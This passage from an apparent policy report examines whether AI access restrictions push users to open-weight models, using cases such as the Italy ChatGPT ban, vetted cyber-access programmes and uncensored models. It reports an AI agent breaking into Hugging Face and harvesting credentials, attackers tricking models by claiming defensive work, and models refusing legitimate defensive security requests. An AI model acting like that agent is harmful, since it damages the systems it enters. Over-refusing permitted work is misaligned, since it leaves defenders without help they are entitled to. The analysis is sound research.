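Many Italian users looked for a way around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 GitHub users in Italy and other European countries. Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. To see how they adapted, the researchers looked at Google searches for VPNs, which can make a user appear to be in another country, and at traffic on Tor, a network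 that hides where its users are. They used trends in other countries to estimate what the Italian figures would have been without the ban.

VPN searches rose well above that estimate. The number of people entering Tor through bridges, which are harder for authorities to block than its ordinary entry points, also rose significantly on the first working day. Ordinary Tor use increased only slightly. TechRadar's *VPN downloads skyrocket following Italy ChatGPT ban* reports AtlasVPN's estimate that VPN traffic from Italy rose by 400%, but AtlasVPN sells VPNs.

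Later research found smaller effects on programmers' work. Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, studied more than 36,000 GitHub users. Hua summarises their result as no change in experienced developers' overall output. These developers still had GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, compared developers in Italy, France and Portugal and estimated that access to ChatGPT raised productivity by 6.4%. They studied only the first week of the ban, because people who got around it would otherwise hide part of its effect. They found that VPN searches returned to normal once the ban ended.

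Italians who used a VPN in 2023 stayed with a sanctioned provider, because their requests still went to OpenAI. A VPN could not help Fable 5's users in June 2026, because Anthropic had switched the model off everywhere.

None of these studies measured open-weight use. In spring 2023, open-weight chatbots were much worse than ChatGPT and difficult to run, so most Italians had little to switch to. The same ban today would probably lead more people to use open-weight models.

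### Resold Claude access in China

A grey market supplies Claude to people in China. TechRadar's *The great AI Irony* describes research that Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab published in May 2026. Qian documented resellers called "transfer stations" that advertise openly online and sell access to Claude for as little as a tenth of the official price. Many keep prices this low by abusing free trials, splitting one subscription among dozens of customers or paying with stolen card details.

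The buyers live in China, which produces most of the best open-weight models. They could use DeepSeek or Qwen lawfully and cheaply, yet they choose a foreign service that may cut them off at any time. This suggests that, for some users, a free and capable open-weight model is not a full substitute for a closed one. The trade is much weaker evidence of how many people would pay Anthropic's full prices, because a 90% discount removes the main advantage of an open-weight model. The total size of the trade is also unknown.

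Some resellers' customers may not be getting Claude at all. China's Ministry of State Security has warned that resellers secretly substitute other models, encrypt traffic poorly and may keep users' data. The ministry has its own reasons to discourage the use of American AI, but resellers do have an incentive to cheat because customers may find it hard to tell which model answered them. Customers who are given a cheap open-weight model instead are using an uncontrolled model without knowing it.

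If Anthropic opened its service to China, some of these customers would presumably move to ordinary accounts under their own names, and Anthropic would know more about people whose requests it already receives. That would improve oversight, but it would reduce open-weight use only if people who now run Chinese models also switched. The resale trade provides no evidence on whether they would.

### From losing access to widening it

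Fable 5's withdrawal removed one model but left Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the other closed models available. The reverse policy would give more people access to the best model when they already have the second-best. Judging by where Fable 5's users went, most of the new use would come from other closed models, much as new versions of Claude had taken their early use from older ones on OpenRouter. Giving people closed models when they had none could have a larger effect on open-weight use, but the suspension did not test that.

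Fable 5's return widened access but had no visible effect on open-weight use. Open-weight models accounted for 28.4% of tokens on Vercel's gateway on 24 June, during the suspension, and 62% on 22 August, according to Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026). Cheap new models were driving that growth, which might have been faster without Fable 5. But Fable 5 was expensive and had strict limits, so it was never likely to win back customers who had left to save money.

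Withdrawing a longer-established model might disrupt its users much more. Fable 5 had been out for three days, so hardly any company had built a product around it. Withdrawing a model after a year would force customers to rebuild their software, and some might switch to an open-weight model to avoid having to rebuild again. Those customers might be slow to return to the sanctioned service, as were the viewers who turned to piracy when NBC left iTunes.

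The suspension did make some people think about that risk. The founder of a music start-up told AFP that it was "a powerful moment" for seeing open models as an alternative (eNCA, *US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*). *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that such cut-offs may lead other countries to rely more on open weights, because even allies can lose a closed model overnight. These are opinions and predictions, and by August the investors Hammond interviewed were less worried. Still, better prices and fewer refusals would do little for a customer who mainly worries that a government might order the service to stop. Anthropic could not have promised to keep Fable 5 running in June, but nobody can withdraw a model that a company has already downloaded.

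## Vetted access for security researchers

OpenAI and Anthropic refuse many hacking requests from the public but answer them for verified computer security professionals. This is the closest AI has come to a licensed supply for a group that ordinary services turn away. Vetting removes many of the refusals that push researchers towards open-weight models, but it adds identity checks, waiting and, usually, stored records. OpenAI has approved 2,000 organisations, but it is unclear how many would otherwise have used open-weight models, which have become much better at hacking.

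### Why defence looks like attack

A researcher who finds a flaw in a program often writes an exploit, code that takes advantage of the flaw, to prove the flaw is real or to check that a repair works. A criminal writes the same code to break in. Someone investigating a break-in has to examine the intruder's commands and malicious software, and may need to paste them into an AI model. Legitimate and criminal requests differ in who is asking and whose computers are involved, and the text of a request can't establish either.

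Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, measured how often models refuse legitimate work for this reason. They studied 2,390 exchanges from an American competition in which student teams defend live computers against professional attackers. All the requests were legitimate, but the models refused 12.2%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2% and Meta's open-weight Llama 3.3 70B 6.6%. The models refused 30.5% of requests with words such as "exploit" or "payload" and 11.2% of the rest.

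Refusals were most common for system hardening (43.8%), which means closing a computer's weak points before an attack, and for malware analysis (34.3%). The models never refused to analyse logs, the records of a computer's activity.

Requests in which students said that their work was authorised were refused more often (21.8%) than other requests (11.6%). Criminals make the same claim, and *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* (2026), a Reuters report in AsiaOne, describes recent attackers who persuaded models that they were doing defensive work.

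The exact rates may not apply to current models, since all three date from 2024, and Campbell and colleagues counted vague answers as refusals. But no model can verify a claim that someone types into it. Vetted access avoids this problem by checking the person in advance and attaching the permission to their account.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started its programme in February 2026. Individuals prove their identity on a website and companies apply through an OpenAI representative, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. Approved accounts get versions of the existing models that block fewer security requests. In April, OpenAI began expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It offered some of them GPT-5.4-Cyber, which it had trained to refuse less.

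By May there were three levels of access. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites:

- With ordinary access, GPT-5.5 declined to write an exploit and offered to help find vulnerable software instead.
- With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the exploit and a deliberately vulnerable server to try it on, but it declined to attack a live web address.
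- GPT-5.5-Cyber, the most permissive model, wrote a program for attacking live addresses and checked that it worked by breaking into a vulnerable test system.

OpenAI did not intend GPT-5.5-Cyber to be much better at hacking than GPT-5.5, so the top level of access mainly changed what researchers could ask for. Even for vetted researchers with trusted access, GPT-5.5 blocks requests to steal passwords, hide on a computer, deploy malware or attack other people's systems.

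A criminal who took over a vetted account would get its permissions. From June, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to turn on stronger login security. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems resist phishing, in which attackers trick people into revealing their passwords.

In August, OpenAI replaced these levels with two tiers of a wider programme called Daybreak. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* recommends that most defenders start with Daybreak Blue, which offers general models such as GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive work. Daybreak Red offers models trained specifically for security. According to OpenAI's help page, users of either tier may work only on systems they own or have permission to test.

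OpenAI's *Daybreak for frontline defenders* says the company has admitted thousands of defenders in 2,000 approved organisations. This figure counts sanctioned users but doesn't measure how many switched from open-weight models. Many of these organisations were probably already OpenAI customers. If so, vetting gave them more help from the same supplier and may not have replaced any open-weight use.

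### Project Glasswing and the Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic began with a much smaller group when it launched Project Glasswing in April 2026, giving its most capable model, Claude Mythos Preview, to organisations that secure critical software. Other organisations spent the next two months lobbying for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic added 150 organisations in 15 countries in June, bringing the total to about 200.

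A general release would need safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse and precise enough to allow defensive work. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* acknowledged that the company had not developed such safeguards and knew of no other developer that had. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public that month, it favoured strong safeguards over precise ones. Dianne Penn, an Anthropic product manager, told Axios that the company was being deliberately conservative and that Fable 5 might refuse some legitimate security work.

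The Cyber Verification Program, which also began in April, is open to many more people. It originally had one level of access and covered only Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models. On 6 October it gained three tiers, all of which include Mythos models. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| Tier | Who can apply | What it permits | Users | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
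| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals with a paid account | Responding to break-ins, analysing malware, confirming flaws | No default limit | Identity or business check, secure login |
| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks, writing exploits | Up to 75 | Evidence of security expertise, background checks, company-controlled devices |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised test attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Up to 25 | In-depth review with the US government |

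Anthropic prohibits some activities in every tier, including extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Existing Glasswing members move to Specialized Access without applying again.

### What applicants give up

An individual who wants Defense Access needs a passport or other photo ID, and may have to take a live selfie. Anthropic aims to decide within two days. Its target for Red Team Access is two weeks, but high demand has slowed those reviews. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days.

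Registration put off many cannabis users in Uruguay, but it may bother security professionals less, since many already work under their own names. Keeping their work confidential is a more serious concern. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so it can look for misuse. It exempts organisations already exempted for Fable or Mythos models, and plans to let some others store the data on cloud systems they control. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI may also restrict its more permissive models for customers who want it to keep no records.

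Some researchers may not qualify even if they accept these terms. The tiers cover work on an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests its clients' systems needs separate approval for each service it sells. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says the company also considers whether anyone could force an applicant to hand over access. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Applicants it rejects can still use open-weight models.

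Users' accounts differ widely. One researcher reports in AppSec Santa (2026) that Claude blocked some work in the morning and Anthropic approved an application to the programme that afternoon. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (2026), a software engineer complains that Claude's safeguards stopped it from fixing an easily repaired flaw it had found in the engineer's own product. The engineer objects to the wait, the ID check, the data retention and the chance of rejection, and points out that criminals can use altered open-weight models without asking anyone. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security*, a team similarly reports that both Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol refused its security requests.

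These accounts explain why people might leave closed services, but there seems to be no public count of researchers who moved to open-weight models, or of those who came back after a company vetted them. Nobody can estimate a displacement ratio for vetted access without this information. OpenAI and Anthropic could collect it by asking applicants which models they were using and asking again a few months after approval.

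### The Hugging Face break-in

The clearest example of a company turning to an open-weight model because of refusals is Hugging Face, a model library. In July 2026 an AI agent broke into some of its computers, collected login credentials and moved between its systems over a weekend.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct what the agent had done from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading closed models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own machines. The analysis took hours rather than the days it would usually take.

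The closed models were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which "refused a large part of that work", according to Fortune (2026). After Fable 5's withdrawal in June, its users could switch to Opus 4.8, and most of those whom researchers could track did. The result was different for Hugging Face because Opus refused too, so switching to it could not solve the problem. If several closed models refuse the same work, an open-weight model becomes the obvious alternative.

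The attacker turned out to be a combination of OpenAI models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that it had added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme.

That programme was already five months old, but vetting is little help in an emergency unless a company has applied beforehand. Hugging Face needed an answer within hours, and even Anthropic's fastest tier now has a two-day target. OpenAI's approval also doesn't prevent refusals by Anthropic's models, so a company that wants a choice of closed models has to pass more than one provider's vetting.

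Vetting would have solved only part of the problem, because customers of a closed service have to send it their data even if it relaxes its refusals. By running GLM-5.2 itself, Hugging Face kept the attacker's data and the exposed credentials on its own systems. It advised other defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack, to avoid refusals and keep such data private. Hugging Face added that it was not arguing against safeguards on hosted models.

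Few companies could switch to an open-weight model as easily as Hugging Face, which works with these models every day and had the hardware to run a large one. Cisco Talos' *The safety penalty* warns that refusals make closed models unreliable for defenders, but concedes that most security teams can't realistically run advanced models in-house. A team without the hardware might use a hosted open-weight model, try an older closed one or do the work by hand, so many refusals probably don't lead to local use.

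### A shrinking lead in hacking ability

Vetted access is worth the trouble only if it gives researchers a better model than they can download. In the UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. For models released between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

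The range reflects two kinds of test. On 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. AISI also simulated a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI considered the simulations weaker evidence because it had fewer of them and they lacked the active defenders of a real network.

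The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also judged GLM-5.2's hacking ability to be close to that of Opus 4.6 in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 then did better than GLM-5.2 in preliminary tests by the two institutes, and CAISI reports that the model's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting to develop exploits.

Open-weight models were also cheaper, and a researcher who gets through vetting still has to pay the closed model's price. AISI calculated that GLM-5.2 cost $6.12 per task and Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 on tasks that both models always solved. On the tasks that DeepSeek V4-Pro and Opus 4.5 both always solved, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50.

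Unvetted researchers may not benefit from the closed models' lead. Fable 5 sends security questions to an older model, which may also refuse to answer, so they may be choosing between an open-weight model's answer and no answer. Vetting lets them benefit from the better model, but only until an open-weight model matches it.

AISI warned that its estimate of the lag might not hold for the large jump in hacking ability that came with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If it does hold, an open-weight model would match them between August and November.

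Near the start of that period, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which it had trained specifically to find security flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*. Two closed models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored lower on CyberGym but higher on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can develop exploits.

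Defenders who mainly wanted to find flaws in their own software therefore had little reason to apply for vetted access to Fable's generation of models. Teams that test systems by attacking them had more to gain. By October, Anthropic's vetted users also had newer models, including Opus 5.5, which Anthropic called its most capable model yet for security work. A vetted service needs regular improvements like this to keep its advantage, because its identity checks and data rules remain just as burdensome for applicants when that advantage shrinks.

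### Z.ai's two-week gate

Z.ai also vetted users in its staged release of GLM-5.3, but only for about two weeks before it released the weights. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai also planned to reserve the most sensitive hacking functions for verified users of its "trusted access" programme.

Z.ai then published the 320-billion-parameter model under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it with very few conditions, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Once the weights were out, the verified programme could restrict access only to Z.ai's own service. A researcher who didn't want to register could download the model instead.

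The delay gave defenders a head start. Z.ai reported that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, some in widely used software such as Linux, and offered to scan open-source projects for their maintainers. But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws and get the fixes to everyone who uses the software.

### The case for gates and the case against

The labs argue that restricting access gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can get similar models. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) credits Project Glasswing with providing such a period, and OpenAI makes the same argument for Daybreak. AISI's estimates suggest that such a period exists and lasts several months. But it helps only the organisations that get access, and Hugging Face had not joined OpenAI's programme when it needed help.

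Critics consider the effort largely pointless. Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models were improving too fast for restrictions on Mythos to matter. Lukasz Olejnik of King's College London told Reuters that restrictions put defenders at a disadvantage if attackers can use capable unrestricted models. Hugging Face co-founder Clément Delangue called for all defenders to have powerful models without restrictions, "especially open ones". His company has a commercial interest in open models, as OpenAI and Anthropic do in selling closed ones.

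Much of this disagreement depends on how much more capable closed models are than the models attackers can already download. Where the difference is small, refusals withhold little from attackers but still obstruct defenders. GLM-5.3's results suggest that the difference is smaller for finding flaws than for exploiting them, which favours relaxing the rules on finding and repairing flaws first. The labs already do this to some extent. Anthropic lets anyone use its public models to review code and patch known flaws, and requires the strictest checks for attacks on critical systems.

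Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Baird, told Reuters that the labs should replace uniform refusals with controlled access to particular abilities. Anthropic has tried one version of this because it believes the greatest risk comes from letting people give a model their own instructions. Since August, its business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 to scan their code through a product called Claude Security. The product returns a list of flaws and suggested repairs, but customers can't ask the model for an exploit. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes a similar arrangement in which approved partners build the company's models into their security products.

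Products like these could reach a hospital or water company that would never apply for vetted access or run a large model itself. They are less useful to researchers who need to ask their own questions, and Anthropic does not yet let its vetted customers sell products that allow this.

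## Sexual content, role-play and privacy

Security professionals can get a model that refuses less by proving who they are, but adults still can't get ChatGPT to write explicit fiction. OpenAI announced in October 2025 that it would allow this. Some of these adults use open-weight models instead, as do people who don't want any company to keep a record of what they type. An identity check may win back few of them. When American states made pornography sites check ages, most adults either got around the restrictions or used sites that ignored the law.

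### Role-play on OpenRouter

In role-play, a user gives the model a character and continues a story or conversation with it. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play made up about 52% of the tokens that open-weight models processed on OpenRouter in the second half of 2025. Programming came second, at 15–20%. By contrast, more than 80% of Claude's tokens went to programming and technology.

Most of this role-play was not obviously sexual. Across open and closed models, nearly 60% of role-play tokens fell under role-playing games and 15.4% under adult content. If open-weight models had the same mix, adult content made up about 8% of all their tokens.

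That figure is probably too low. The labels come from an automatic classifier that processed only the first 1,000 characters of a prompt, and a story can turn sexual later. The classifier was applied to only about 0.25% of requests, all from users who had opted into data sharing in return for lower prices. People who write about sex are probably less likely to agree to share their data.

Closed models' share of role-play fell from about 70% in May 2025 to 42% late that year. Aubakirova and colleagues think open models gained partly because they filter less. But if total role-play grew by two-thirds over those months, closed models could have lost that much share while processing as many role-play tokens as before. Price may matter too, since role-play is one of the cheaper uses on OpenRouter.

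Few of these role-players could have been using uncensored models, which are altered to stop refusing requests. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one among the 529 models on OpenRouter in October 2025. Ordinary open-weight models were evidently permissive enough for most role-play there. Someone who wants an uncensored model usually has to run it at home or find a specialist host.

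### Uncensored models and their copies

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) counted 3,471 original uncensored models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Making them became easier when an automated tool appeared in November 2025, and the number published rose from about 89 a month to about 338.

Other accounts then compress these models to fit on ordinary computers and upload the results. 10a Labs found 8,164 such copies, an average of 2.4 for each original. If Hugging Face deletes an original, the copies remain on other accounts and other sites. One such site is the library of Ollama, a program that installs a model with a single command. One of the largest copying accounts and its 936 compressed models have since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of those models still circulate.

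Three accounts made 52% of the copies, while more than 1,000 accounts made the originals. Acting against those three would therefore affect more of the supply than acting against three original publishers. But much of the copying is automated, so other accounts could probably take over.

Sokhansanj found that 8,608 repositories of uncensored models on Hugging Face had received 43.1 million downloads by September 2025. Models from five accounts made up 60.6% of those downloads. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary model, had 38.4 million downloads alone. Because the search for uncensored models included the word "roleplay", the total may include models trained for storytelling without having their refusals removed.

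Download counts are a poor guide to the number of users. A rented machine may download the same file every time it starts, while a single download can serve all of a website's users. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and many altered models can be downloaded without a login.

10a Labs also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended uncensored models. It classified 37% as general chatbots, 16% as cybersecurity tools and 16% as document-processing tools. Only 92, or about 6%, were specifically for sexual role-play or stories, although people can use a general chatbot for those purposes too.

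The same study classified 25% of the applications as explicitly malicious, meaning designed for purposes such as fraud or writing malware. The other 75% could serve lawful or harmful purposes. These percentages are rough because an AI model classified the applications and nobody checked its work. They also count applications rather than users, and one popular chatbot may have more users than hundreds of hobby projects.

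Some of the demand is plainly lawful. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* mentions security research and police simulations of terrorist attacks. Several people on X said they had used altered models to generate pornography. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, objects to a few companies deciding what is acceptable. A more permissive commercial service would not resolve his objection, because a company would still set the limits.

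A better model may not attract these users either. The most common model size in Sokhansanj's data was about 8 billion parameters, which is small enough to run on a personal computer and far smaller than the leading models. Someone satisfied with a story from a model that size has little use for a closed model's lead in coding or science.

Convenience seems to matter more. The number of new applications using uncensored models rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to at least 140 by late 2025. Growth sped up in mid-2025, before the surge in new models, and 10a Labs links this faster growth to Ollama making models easier to install. Easier installation reduces closed services' advantage in convenience.

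### OpenAI's adult mode

In October 2025 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT would soon produce erotica for verified adults (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*). He acknowledged that restrictions meant to protect people with mental health problems had made ChatGPT "less useful/enjoyable" for many others, according to MediaPost's *OpenAI Moves Into Erotica, Behind Age-Gated ChatGPT*.

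OpenAI planned to launch this "adult mode" in December 2025, then postponed it to early 2026. In March it shelved the plan indefinitely, saying it first wanted to study the long-term effects of sexual chats and emotional attachment. The feature still had no launch date in September, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) gives several reasons for the decision. When engineers trained models on sexual material, the models also produced scenes of incest and bestiality that proved hard to filter out. Advisers feared that users would form unhealthy attachments. Some investors thought the product had too little upside to justify the damage to OpenAI's reputation.

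Checking users' ages was another obstacle. OpenAI planned to use software to estimate each user's age rather than require a document from everyone. The software mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags*. At that rate, it would have let in about 12 million of ChatGPT's roughly 100 million weekly users under 18.

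OpenAI has since tightened its rules for teenagers. *ChatGPT for Teens* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company began moving every user it identified as under 18 to a version of ChatGPT that avoids romantic language.

OpenAI's adult mode never launched, so it provides no evidence on whether a more permissive ChatGPT would reduce open-weight use. Most of its users would probably have been existing ChatGPT customers, because there are so many of them. Some would otherwise have used an open-weight model, but others would have done without, and much of the new use would therefore have been market expansion.

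Smaller companies already sell what OpenAI decided not to. Venice.ai, for example, offers uncensored models alongside mainstream ones. 10a Labs found that it charged $0.20 per million input tokens for a general uncensored model and $0.50 for one meant for role-play. Customers could run a similar model at home for the cost of electricity, so they evidently don't choose on price alone.

Venice also commissioned a downloadable, uncensored model from a well-known developer, and other accounts made 73 compressed copies of it on Hugging Face. A permissive hosted service can therefore attract people who would otherwise run a model locally while also giving them another model to run.

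### When a service removes what people came for

Two companion apps have taken away features their users valued. Replika removed erotic role-play in February 2023 and restored it the next month for people who had joined before the change. Character.AI, where people talk to invented characters, barred under-18s from open-ended chats in November 2025.

A fall in either app's traffic would not show where its users went. They could have moved to another companion app, started running a model at home, or stopped using AI companions. Switching apps is much easier than running a model at home, so angry customers don't necessarily turn to local models. The company may have wanted minors to stop.

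Pornography sites offer better evidence. In December 2020 Pornhub, the largest of them, removed all videos from unverified uploaders after *The New York Times* reported allegations that it hosted non-consensual material. Its library shrank overnight from 13.7 million videos to under 3 million, while its main rivals' libraries did not change, according to slides by Madio, Mitchell and colleagues.

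In *Asymmetric Content Moderation in Search Markets*, Madio, Mitchell and colleagues compared daily traffic to different websites across countries. They estimated that removing the videos cut Pornhub's traffic by 41% within a month, and that much of the lost traffic went to competing sites. The removal may not explain the whole fall, because Visa and Mastercard stopped processing Pornhub's payments the same month and bad publicity may have put some visitors off.

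Even so, Pornhub lost about 80% of its videos and kept more than half of its traffic. An AI company that bans some sexual content might similarly keep most of its users, but those who left would probably be the ones who most wanted the banned content.

### Age checks on pornography sites

In January 2023, Louisiana introduced the first American law requiring pornography sites to verify users' ages. By January 2026, 25 states had such laws in force, according to *Adequately Tailoring Age Verification Regulations* (2026). The Supreme Court upheld Texas's law 6–3 in June 2025.

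Pornhub blocked access in nearly every state that passed such a law, so even adults willing to show identification couldn't use it. Its two largest rivals, XVideos and XNXX, ignored the laws and stayed open to everyone.

Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, measured the effects with a panel of about 550,000 American internet users whose devices recorded the sites they visited. They compared the change in states where Pornhub had just closed with the change over the same weeks in states where it was still open. The comparison ran from 16 weeks before each closure to eight weeks after. The two groups had similar trends before the closures, which makes the comparison more believable.

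The panel recorded visits even when people used a VPN to appear to be in another state. Time on Pornhub fell by 54%, and Brown and colleagues attribute nearly all of the remaining time to VPNs. The table breaks down the time that devices spent on the 25 largest adult sites before the restrictions.

| What happened to the time | Minutes per device per week | Share of all time | Share of time on sites that complied |
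|---|---|---|---|
| Was already on sites that ignored the law | 2.29 | 49% | |
| Continued on complying sites, mostly through VPNs | 1.41 | 30% | 59% |
| Moved to sites that ignored the law | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |
| Stopped | 0.49 | 10% | 21% |

The laws reduced use by only about a tenth. They also cut complying sites' share of viewing time from 51% to 34%. Nearly all of that 34% came from people using VPNs to avoid the restrictions, so very little viewing took place behind an age check.

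Those who switched sites went almost entirely to XVideos and XNXX. Brown and colleagues found no meaningful movement to obscure sites outside the top 25, which weakens the claim that age checks push people into the darkest parts of the internet. Users seem to take the nearest familiar alternative. Someone whom ChatGPT refuses might therefore turn to another hosted service rather than install a model.

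*Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (Lang, Listyg and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in Google searches. It combined data from states without age-verification laws to estimate what would have happened in the states that passed them if they hadn't. Three months after a law passed, searches for the largest complying site were down 51%, searches for its main non-complying rival were up 48.1%, and searches for VPNs were up 23.6%. The first two changes don't cancel out, because the percentages have different starting points. Google also judges location by internet address, so people using VPNs can be missing from their own state's figures.

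The laws aim to protect children, but neither study can isolate how children responded. Brown and colleagues' panel included only adults, and their indirect evidence about children conflicts. People aged 18 to 24 were less likely to stop using adult sites than those aged 25 to 44, but use fell more on computers in households with children. The panel also missed private browsing and consisted mostly of desktop computers, although most people watch pornography on phones.

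A bigger problem with applying these results to AI services is that Pornhub mostly blocked access instead of checking identities. The results therefore measure what people do when they lose access, and some might have shown identification if Pornhub had let them. The exception is Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed open and used an outside company to check ages. Its owner, Aylo, has said that traffic there fell by about 80%. Aylo campaigned against these laws, and its figure may count people who used VPNs as lost visitors.

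An adult mode would give ChatGPT's users a new option that they could ignore, whereas Pornhub's visitors lost something they had been able to use anonymously. An identity check on that option would therefore be unlikely to drive away people who use ChatGPT for other things. But people who already get explicit stories from an open-weight model without showing identification would need some other reason to switch.

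Brown and colleagues discuss a less intrusive design, in which a phone stores its owner's verified age and passes it on to websites. That would make VPNs less useful for avoiding age checks. It would have no effect on sites that don't check age, or on models running on people's own computers, which don't check it either.

### Privacy as a separate motive

Some people would avoid a monitored service even if it answered every request. They may want to discuss an illness, a legal problem or a sexual fantasy without a company keeping a record. Lower prices and fewer refusals don't address that concern, and an identity check makes it worse by linking the conversation to a name.

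A service can estimate age from behaviour instead of asking for a document, but it then has to study what people do. OpenAI's plan would have spared most adults an identity check but involved more analysis of their conversations. A service that neither checks documents nor studies behaviour can't keep children out, which is one reason sexual content is harder to offer than vetted security tools. Another reason is that few people would want to apply for erotica under their own names.

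A company's promise to delete conversations helps only if the company can keep it. For several months in 2025, an American court order required OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted evidence for its copyright case. Someone running a model at home faces other risks, such as a stolen laptop, but no provider holds a copy of their conversations.

There is little evidence on how many people choose local models for privacy. OpenRouter could estimate how much its customers would pay for privacy by varying the discount it gives them for sharing data and counting how many accept. But these customers have already chosen a hosted service, so the estimate would leave out the most cautious people.

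### Services that keep fewer records

Several services try to offer some of the privacy of a local model. The simplest approach is to delete requests once the model has answered them. Venice says that it keeps conversations in the user's browser and not on its servers. In 2025, Proton, a Swiss company known for encrypted email, launched Lumo, a chatbot that keeps no logs and encrypts saved chats so that Proton can't read them.

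Even when a company encrypts saved chats, its server ordinarily has to decrypt a request to answer it, so the user must trust the company not to read or copy the text. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, processes requests on servers designed to stop even Apple's staff from seeing them, and outside researchers can inspect the software. This protection is stronger than a promise, but it still depends on the hardware and software working as Apple intended.

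With any of these designs, the operator can still refuse requests automatically and withdraw a dangerous model. The main loss is the ability to investigate afterwards or notice a pattern across many conversations.

OpenAI's measures against child sexual abuse material illustrate the difference. In November 2026, its *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse* introduced new interventions. ChatGPT now warns users who ask for material that sexualises children, directs them to help and suspends their accounts for 24 hours, according to Technopolis News' *OpenAI launches CSAM detection tools and ChatGPT warnings* (2026). Repeat offenders can lose their accounts permanently.

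A service that kept no records could show the warning but could not identify repeat offenders. It could instead count each account's violations without storing the conversations. Users would then have to trust the filter, since nobody could check whether it had wrongly flagged an innocent request.

Such mistakes are common enough to matter. OpenAI also released an image classifier that scores unfamiliar images to guide human reviewers. Technopolis News reports that in early tests with partner companies, the classifier flagged 48% fewer images and caught the same number of abusive ones. So at least 48% of the images flagged before were false alarms. A service that never lets staff see an image has to act on the classifier's score alone or let the image through.

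A non-logging service's effect on oversight depends on where its users come from. It places some controls on people who previously ran an uncensored model at home, but people who switch from ordinary ChatGPT are monitored much less. If it drew ten people from ChatGPT for every one who had been running a model locally, it would reduce local use but leave more AI use unmonitored than before.

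## Criminal users, and whether fewer users means less harm

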